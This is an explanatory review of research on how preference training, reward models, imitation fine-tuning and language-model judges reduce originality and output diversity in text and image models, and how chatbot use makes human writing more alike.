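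Preferences also depend on who is judging. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers trained in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges, judging blind, preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases, so they were not rejecting all machine writing.

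This experiment shows how much results can depend on the choice of raters, although it compared quality of imitation rather than unusualness. A reward model trained on lay judgements would learn preferences that experts reject. Those preferences would be wrong for a literary editor but might suit most other people very well.

Readers don't always mark originality down. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) held a poetry contest between a base model and several post-trained versions. Human judges rated the base model's poems as the most original, while the post-trained models' poems seemed to gain pleasantness at the expense of originality. Yet in this small sample, a poem's originality was almost unrelated to how much people preferred it, with a correlation of about −0.08.

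### The tenth similar answer

A rater who sees a pair of answers once can't report how she would feel about the tenth answer of the same kind. Suppose a joke is worth 1.0 the first time someone hears it and loses 0.3 with every repeat, while a fresh joke is worth 0.8. She should choose the first joke if she hasn't heard it, but the fresh one if she has heard the first joke once, because a repeat is worth only 0.7. If ten raters each compare the two jokes once, all ten will accurately vote for the first joke, and a chatbot trained on those votes could tell it to one person ten times.

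This problem would remain even if α were zero, because it comes from what the rater has seen before the comparison rather than from a preference for typical text. It is also compatible with the mere exposure effect, since someone can enjoy puns partly because she grew up with them and still be sick of one she has heard twice today.

Professional raters read many similar answers in a day, so they may tire of stock phrases. Because training usually treats each label as independent, their fatigue would appear as noise, or as a mild penalty on those phrases for all users, even those who have never seen them.

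### The Infinity-Chat study

Most preference data sets contain only a few judgements of each answer, too few to show whether people disagree about an unusual one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more judgements per answer in *Artificial Hivemind*. They first built Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot. About 58% of the requests asked for creative content, and 15% asked for brainstorming or ideas.

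The researchers then tested more than 70 models to see how similar their answers were. They gave detailed results for 25 models, which each answered 100 of the requests, 50 times per request. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score near 1 means that two texts have nearly the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

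Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but such pairs are usually about different subjects. Jiang and colleagues describe them in the current version of their paper as only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above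 0.8, since they shared a topic, vocabulary and format. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so these shared features don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much of the similarity is specific to language models.

The two teams also disagreed about metaphors. Jiang and colleagues reported that 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models formed two main visual clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had another language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6% (some answers made several comparisons). In 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with Schaeffer's, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.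 So the description of two clusters was wrong, but one comparison dominated even more than it suggests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

For 50 of the requests, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers and 25 people compare the two answers in each of ten pairs, which gave 31,250 judgements in all. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared the average human judgements with the scores of six reward models and four language-model judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. Agreement was substantially lower for answers of similar average quality and for answers that divided the raters.

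Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which leads training to overvalue one of them. The worry is reasonable because an optimiser can turn even a tiny gap between scores into a strong preference. But part of the drop in agreement would occur even if a reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between scores and quality is 0.89. If we keep only answers of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.51, although the errors are no larger.

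A lower correlation also doesn't show whether reward models score unusual answers too low, too high, or erratically. To find out, we need tests in which one answer is known to be more original.

### Reward models on creative writing

A reward model that penalises originality should choose the more creative of two texts less than half the time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, provides one test of this. Twenty language models wrote in many genres, in English and Chinese, and the researchers removed answers with factual errors, bad grammar or other plain faults. Expert raters graded each remaining text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and 2 meant competent but predictable. This produced 1,800 pairs of texts in which at least two of three raters agreed on the better one. In the English pairs, the preferred text typically scored 3 and the other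 2.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used human-written stories from a Reddit forum where members write fiction in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with clearly more votes as better. They included a pair only if the winner was posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead, and balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on another 2,480.

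| Test | Models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* | Four standard reward models, on average | 52.7% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Fourteen language-model judges, on average | 53.9% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Three reward models that write out their reasoning first, on average | 65% |
| Fein and colleagues | Best language-model judge without special training | 73% |
| Fein and colleagues | Best Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the Reddit votes | 78% |

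The standard reward models in *Beyond Correctness* did little better than chance. This suggests that their scores barely reflect the qualities experts value, rather than that they penalize those qualities. Results varied by genre, and some models scored far below 50% on English scripts and Chinese poetry, while others did well in the same genres. Two of the eight rows of results for these models are identical in all but one genre, probably because of a copying error. Leaving one of them out raises the average only to 53.5%. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for models that reason first comes from a single model on the English pairs.

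Training can reduce variety even when the reward model neither rewards nor penalises originality. A rare, original story then scores no higher than a conventional one, so the reward does not make it more common. It may become rarer if training replaces uncommon answers with common ones of equal value.

Fein and colleagues' results suggest that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't cause this indifference. They read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, such as a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or confusing, and one had too many characters for its length. A reward model trained on such votes agreed with readers 78% of the time, so it may well have learned to reward some kinds of surprise. But the reading was informal, and people who vote on a fiction forum probably enjoy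 surprises more than the average rater of chatbot answers does.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so a preference for familiar text in these judges could also affect training. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) recounts a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that such judges give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. A judge may then seem to favour its own writing only because that writing is the most predictable to it.

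Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training creates or strengthens this preference. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. The trained models wrote more predictable stories than the base models did. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, choosing the better story in each pair. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's, although a rise of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, and training didn't detectably strengthen that preference.

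The judges did much worse when asked which story was more creative. As a check, the researchers paired intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. The base models usually chose the intact story, but all the trained models failed the check. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, possibly because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. When asked which text was better, it chose the intact story 88% of the time. A developer who tried to increase originality by asking such a judge which text was more creative could end up rewarding nonsense.

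Other tests do find a preference for conventional writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and automatic ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini, it found that a judge preferred typical AI style to the unpredictability of human stories. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges compared a science-fiction piece by the French writer Raymond Queneau with an AI rewrite that followed the genre's conventions more closely. Without labels, they chose the rewrite in 30 of 38 trials. They chose it in 18 of 39 when it was correctly labeled as AI-generated, and in 33 of 39 when it was wrongly labeled as human-written. The test used only one pair of texts, and the labels changed the result about as much as any dislike of Queneau's style could have.

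Tests on research ideas separate novelty from good writing more clearly, and they show no consistent penalty for novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) finds that judges lean towards calling an idea moderately novel, which would lower the scores of the most original ideas and raise those of the least original. *BiasScope* (2026) lists the opposite bias, in which judges overvalue information because it is new or unusual.

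Many judges seem unable to recognise novelty reliably. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), plausible changes to the judge's instructions moved its accuracy at picking the more novel of two ideas by more than 50 percentage points. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that judges rated research questions written by language models as highly novel and preferred them to questions from real papers, while field experts preferred the papers' questions. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested several evaluators on ideas that other researchers had already published, and they wrongly rated these as novel between 42% and 100% of the time. One evaluator found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still gave every idea a high novelty score.

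## How much variety do generative models lose in training, and at which stage?

Models can lose variety both in preference training and in the stage that usually comes before it, when they learn to imitate example answers. People often blame preference training when chatbots repeat themselves. *Generative AI mode collapse*, for instance, describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of methods such as RLHF. In a detailed comparison within one family of open models, however, imitation removed more variety than preference training did. The example answers came from other chatbots, so some of the sameness may have begun in those chatbots' own preference training.

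### A mistaken early diagnosis

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it often assigned a probability above 99% to a single next word. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

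Raising the model's temperature did not usefully increase variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the answers soon became incoherent. The most likely words were so much more probable than the rest that nonsense became common before sensible alternatives did.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI appears to have trained it to imitate highly rated answers, mostly from earlier models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, imitation could have passed on its effects. A reply from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, generally did not show mode collapse. The writers later added that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did show RLHF narrowing a model's probabilities.

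### Four ways to measure variety

A reader commenting on that reply suggested measuring variety by meaning as well as wording, because answers can use quite different words and still say much the same thing. Researchers now use several measures. Suppose a model answers one request 16 times.

- **Distinct phrases.** Count the different word sequences in all the answers, then divide by the number expected for that amount of text.
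- **Embedding distance.** This is one minus the similarity in meaning between two answers, calculated much as in Jiang and colleagues' study and averaged over all pairs.
- **Vendi score.** This converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Put the similarities in a 16-by-16 grid, divide by 16, and find the grid's eigenvalues λ. The score is e^(−Σ λ ln λ). If the answers fall into groups with nothing in common, the eigenvalues are just the groups' shares.
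- **Collision probability.** This is the chance that two independently drawn answers match, or Σ p² if p is the probability of each answer. One divided by this chance is another effective number.

| The 16 answers | Average distance | Vendi score | Collision probability | One divided by collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifteen the same, one unrelated | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
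| Eight of one kind, eight of another | 0.53 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 16 |

The measures agree on these simple cases, but they can disagree on real text. For example, sixteen rewordings of one joke contain many distinct phrases, but the embedding distance between them is near zero. No two of them match exactly, so a collision measure for long texts has to count partial similarity. Random nonsense would also score as highly varied on most of these measures, so a fall in measured variety is sometimes an improvement.

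### Three training paths from one base model

Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF in *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (2024). According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

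Other researchers tried to find which training stage reduces diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured diversity after each stage. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the workshop paper attributed losses in creative tasks to the reward step, while other studies attributed losses in stories to DPO and losses in reasoning to SFT. None of these earlier studies separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

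Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from the same base model. For each of 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions, they collected 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts.

The "Think" versions write out their reasoning before they answer. In SFT they imitated about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" versions answer directly, and their SFT examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Both versions then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The six "RL-Zero" versions went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

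The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Training path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both of the longer paths. However, the Instruct model started its SFT from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. Variety along this path fell to 38% of the base model's after the first round of SFT, rose to 62% after the second, which used the broader examples, and fell again to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore does not always reduce variety.

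The small effect of DPO in the Think line also needs careful interpretation, because 62% of the variety had already gone by then and DPO had little left to remove. In the Instruct line, where more was left, DPO removed much more. If DPO had come first, more of the loss might have been attributed to it. Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data determine when the loss happens more than how much is lost in the end.

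RL-Zero kept its variety partly because training changed it little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt. The RL-Zero versions scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. One exception is a version trained for longer on code, which raised the share of problems solved on one programming test from 2% to 67%. Its programs still differed from one another about as much overall as the base model's did.

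Karouzos and colleagues also blocked the Think models' written reasoning to see whether it made the answers more alike. They conclude that blocking it does not restore variety, which is right for most tasks but not for summaries of Reddit posts. There, the finished model's average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating a reference summary 13% of the time instead of 38%.

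The experiment covered one model family at one size and did not test RLHF with a reward model fitted to human ratings. A GPT model judged some of the DPO pairs, and the final stage relied on checking answers instead of predicting approval.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong in different ways, and that variety isn't useful. To separate it from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers.

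On GSM8K, the average distance among all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the finished Think model. Among correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. Most of the fall therefore remained with the mistakes excluded, which means that the correct solutions had become more alike.

The split depended on the task. By the paper's calculation, real narrowing made up 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about things like format. It made up 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and less than 10% on another (HumanEval). These shares are rough, since the average distances in the same paper imply more than 60% for MBPP. A prompt also counted for a model only if that model gave at least two correct answers, so the base model's correct answers may come from a different, easier set of problems.

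Variety among answers is useful even when a question has only one right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers differ from one another and the right answer tends to be the most common. The same procedure adds only 0.4 points for the finished Think model. The Think model is still the better choice for generating a single answer, since its first answer is more accurate than the base model's most common answer of 16.

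### Better stories that are more alike

Stories have no right answer, so the same split can't be made for them. The base model's output was most varied on this task, with a Vendi score of 6.9 for 16 stories. After training, both the Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6, and their embedding distance had fallen by 63%. Yet a language-model judge (GPT-4.1 mini) preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

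The measures gave conflicting results for these stories. For the Think model, the distinct-phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording for much the same content. Part of the rise may instead come from less repetition within each story, since base models tend to repeat themselves and this also lowers the distinct-phrase score. A measure of whether statements in different stories contradict one another hardly changed, so the stories still differed in what happened even though their general meaning had converged.

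The 97% win rate is also less impressive because it was against a base model not trained to follow requests for stories, and the judge saw only one pair of stories at a time.

Most of the improvement and loss of variety came before any preference training. After SFT alone, the Instruct model already beat the base model 93% of the time, and its average distance had fallen from 0.54 to 0.28. DPO raised the win rate to 97% and lowered the distance to 0.23. That is a small gain for someone who wants one story, but someone who wants ten different ones may have been better off before DPO, depending on how many of the stories were worth reading.

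Counting only high-quality outputs can reverse the result. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that preference-tuned models keep more variety than others among such outputs. For example, a base model may produce seven kinds of story, only one of them readable, while a preference-tuned model produces three, all readable.

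### Too much variety as well as too little

A base model is a convenient point of comparison, but there is no reason to think it has the right amount of variety. For some tasks, human answers are a better standard.

*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared ten open models with people on two tasks. One was to choose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and the other was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers simulated a population of individuals by changing each model's temperature or prompt. Preference-trained models were usually no more varied than their base or instruction-tuned counterparts, though some Gemma models were exceptions. No model matched people's variety on the colour task, and the few that did on the similarity task were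 not preference-trained. Preference training seems to have widened an existing gap in variety between models and people.

Skobelev and colleagues measured the gap with a collision ratio, which is the model's collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) divided by people's. Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers to a survey question. Two people then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. A model that gives the same answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time has a collision probability of 0.665, so the ratio is 1.75. The model has too little variety if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

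They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. For each question, they gave the model a description of a demographic group and compared its answer probabilities with that group's real answers. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1. They also compared the structure of programs written to solve programming problems. Programs from both Gemma models were more alike than people's, while those from both Qwen models were less alike.

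The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On code, models with too little variety and models with too much both moved towards the human level. Fine-tuning on small data sets could at first move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it fell.

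The mathematics explains why errors can go either way. Suppose that people split evenly between two answers, and half of all training runs produce a model that splits 60/40 while the other half produce 40/60. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random error therefore pushes towards too little variety. A systematic error can push the other way. If people split 90/10, two of them agree 82% of the time, while a barely trained model that still splits 50/50 agrees with itself only half the time. For any option with human probability p and average model error b, the full result is

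average model collision = human collision + variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b

where the variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one training run to another. Only the last term can be negative. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

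A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers, as it would if it swapped the 50% and 20% answers in the survey example. The experiments involved survey options and short programs, so they do not show that fine-tuning on human stories would produce human variety in fiction. They do help to explain the Olmo results, because a model learns to be about as varied as the sources it imitates, whether those are thousands of people or two chatbots.

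### When ranking accuracy hides a breakdown

Developers often check preference training by testing how well the model ranks answers it has not seen, but this test can miss a complete loss of variety. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four answers about driving. On 600 new sets, it put the best answer first 99.5% of the time. When they asked it to write, almost every output degenerated into repeating the meaningless fragment "textt".

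The training method scored each answer by its average log-probability per token and rewarded only the difference between the scores of better and worse answers. If those scores fall from −1 and −2 to −41 and −42, the difference is still 1, but both answers have become almost impossible for the model to write. The lost probability has to go elsewhere, and in these models most of it usually went to a single token.

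Li and colleagues traced the problem to a shift in the numbers from which the model calculates its next token. The shift was nearly the same for good and bad answers, so it hardly affected the ranking. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model made the copy repeat the fragment too, but adding random shifts of the same size did not. On 60 prompts, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the broken model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to zero.

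Fourteen of the 17 base models tested collapsed in this way, or into forms of one word such as "crash". But they were trained with a ranking method that keeps pushing good and bad answers apart long after the order is right. Ordinary DPO stops pushing them apart much sooner, and only 1% of its outputs were degenerate even with three times the usual training. SimPO, a related method, fell between the two and broke down in some of the longer runs.

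The fault is therefore not a typical result of preference training, and a chatbot that repeats one word has a different problem from one that keeps writing the same story. The experiments are relevant here because they show that a ranking test is a poor guide to what a model will write. Across 17 training runs on general chatbot data, the better a model ranked answers, the lower two separate reward models tended to score its writing, with correlations of about −0.8.

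### Faces, styles and lighting

Image models offer a more direct test of learned preferences, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it trains on a reward model. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with the image generator FLUX.1-dev in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones, and measured the variety in the resulting pictures.

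The table shows results for three existing training methods that used HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to human preferences. Lower numbers mean more variety for faces, but higher numbers mean more variety for the other three qualities.

| Model | Reward score | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
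| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

The two methods that raised the reward score reduced variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO raised the score most and lost about three-quarters of the range of styles. SRPO increased variety on three of the four measures but lowered the reward score, so its result is weak evidence that a model can be trained on this reward without losing variety.

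The reward model favoured smooth, glossy pictures, and gave a high score to one even though the prompt asked for minimalism. When Chen and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced slightly more varied faces than the original FLUX, but their styles were still less varied. So the loss of variety depended on what the reward favoured, as well as on the tendency of any optimiser to concentrate on whatever scores highest.

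These losses are partly failures to follow instructions, because the prompts specified particular looks. If a user requests a black-and-white photograph and gets the usual warm glow, the model's output is less varied and also isn't what the user requested.

### Dividing up the loss

In the Olmo 3 experiment, the stages that reduced variety removed 66 percentage points in total on each of the two longer paths, Think and Instruct. DPO, the only stage that used preferences, removed 4 of those points (about 6%) on the Think path and 23 (about 35%) on the Instruct path. Imitation caused most of the remaining loss. Learned preferences caused a much larger share of the loss in the image models, where training on the reward model was the only change.

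The percentages for Olmo could understate the effect of preference training. The models that wrote the SFT examples had already gone through post-training, so Olmo may have copied narrow habits that those models learned from preference training. These data don't show how much of the 62% arose this way. The percentages could also be a misleading guide to human taste, because language models judged some of the pairs.

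Training can also reduce variety without using preferences. On GSM8K, DPO slightly increased the Instruct model's variety, but the final stage, which rewarded only correct answers, then removed 37% of the base model's variety. Some of the variety lost in such training is error, and on HumanEval nearly all of it was. For stories and contested questions, which have no answer key, it is still unknown how much of the lost variety people would miss.

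Skobelev and colleagues point out that a model that imitates people gets closer to their variety as it sees more of their answers. But collecting more comparisons would not reduce the loss that comes from a bias in raters' judgements or from a training target that concentrates on the top score.

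## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

Someone who gets a stale story from a chatbot can ask again or write her own. But when thousands of people ask once, each may get something better than she would have written alone, while the answers become more alike. Controlled experiments have found this effect in several kinds of writing, though it is usually modest and nobody has traced it to preference learning alone.

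### A cost that no rater sees

Suppose 100 people write stories for the same magazine. Using a chatbot improves a writer's story by 0.4 points. It also makes her story more like the others, which lowers each of the other 99 stories by 0.01 points because readers have already read something similar. She gains 0.4 points, while the others lose 0.99 in total. Each writer does better with the chatbot whatever the others do, but if everyone uses it, every story is 0.59 points worse than if no one did.

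Variety across the magazine is therefore a shared good. A rater who compares a draft written with the chatbot's help to one written without it is right to choose the first, because the loss of variety affects stories she isn't reading. Neither asking more raters nor giving the model each user's history would reveal the loss, since each writer may use the chatbot only once.

The size of the loss matters, though. If each helped story took only 0.003 points off the others, everyone would gain about 0.1 points overall. Often there is no loss at all, as when two strangers send the same birthday poem to different grandmothers. Sameness is harmful when the outputs are seen or compared together, for example in a competition, a pile of college applications or a public debate. Switching to another chatbot may not help much, since Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers.

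### Story ideas from a chatbot

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this with 293 people in Britain who each wrote an eight-sentence story for young adults. They randomly assigned participants to write alone, with the option of one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

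| Change from stories written alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness (suits the audience, could become a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Readers could find the stories more novel even as the stories became more alike, because each reader saw only six, drawn at random from all three groups. They probably judged novelty against what they expected a story to be like, and had no chance to notice that dozens of other writers had used similar ideas.

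Because Doshi and Hauser assigned the groups at random, access to AI ideas caused both changes. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use the tool even though wider use makes stories less distinctive. But the experiment doesn't show that readers would be worse off. The rise in similarity was less than one point on a 100-point scale, and nobody measured how much readers would enjoy a whole book of AI-assisted stories.

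The ideas also helped mostly the less creative writers. For those who scored low on a test of creative word choice, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and ratings of how well written they were by up to 26.6%. The most creative writers gained almost nothing. A teacher might accept slightly more similar stories if the weakest ones improved this much.

Other experiments also suggest that people's work becomes more alike when they use AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would be more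 typical of its group than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Publication bias did not explain the result. The effect was stronger in tasks that narrowed the range of possible ideas than in tasks that allowed almost any answer.

### What writers do with the draft

Doshi and Hauser's writers could not discuss their stories with GPT-4, and nobody paid them to be original. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, changed both conditions. In two experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 Mini. Separately, half the participants could earn a bonus for being more original than others, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

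Most people with access to the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar to one another. Several stories, for example, opened with someone waking up. But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their edits restored much of the missing variety. People offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied camera pitches than people offered a bonus for quality. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. Even with the originality bonus, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people writing alone.

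The bonus in effect pays writers to supply the shared good, which everyday chatbot users seldom have any reason to do. It also modestly reduced technical quality. Practice may not solve the problem either, because participants with more AI experience tended to rely on AI more and to write more similar texts.

### Polishing people's own words

Chatbots can also make writing more alike when the ideas come entirely from people. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues scored more than 880,000 texts for the complexity of their writing and measured the variance of the scores, or how widely they spread.

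Their best-known figure, a fall of 21% to 50% in that variance, comes from a controlled test. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. The models hardly changed the meaning of the texts. The variance fell in 11 of the 12 main comparisons, though one fall was not statistically significant. In the twelfth, Llama 3 raised the variance of the abstracts by 23% when it corrected their grammar.

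This part of the study is causal, since the two versions of each text differed only in the rewriting. But no writer decided which edits to keep, and the models are now old. The change in a typical text is also smaller than the percentages suggest. Variance uses squared distances, so a 21% to 50% fall in variance means that scores lie about 11% to 29% closer to the average.

The remaining evidence of declining variety comes from trends over time. Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. In all three, the variance followed a steeper downward path after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among abstracts, it was already falling, and the decline became almost three times as steep. Many other things could have changed over those years, including who was writing and what they wrote about.

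To link the decline to AI more closely, the researchers used a detector to estimate the share of texts written by AI each month and tested whether that share helped predict later variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for local news. The Reddit test is fragile because it used 20 months of past values for each prediction and had only 83 months of data.

A summary on the science-news site SCIMEX, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared. Only the local news articles showed a statistically significant immediate drop, and they are also the texts where AI use did not predict the variance. Few reporters could have been using ChatGPT one month after its release, so something else may have caused that drop.

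### Facts from chatbots and from web search

When many people look up the same subject, getting similar answers can also affect what they learn. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their measure, like the Vendi score, gives an effective number of different claims.

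The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the first 40 or so pages from a Google search averaged 3,110. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than search, but by these averages it was about 16% less varied.

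This comparison may not favour search for ordinary users. Few people read 40 pages, and people who type the same words into Google see much the same pages at the top. A fairer test would compare what a thousand people learn from the pages they open with what another thousand learn from a chatbot. The measure also counts false claims as variety. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. Wright and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorising more, but some of the smaller models' extra claims could be mistakes.

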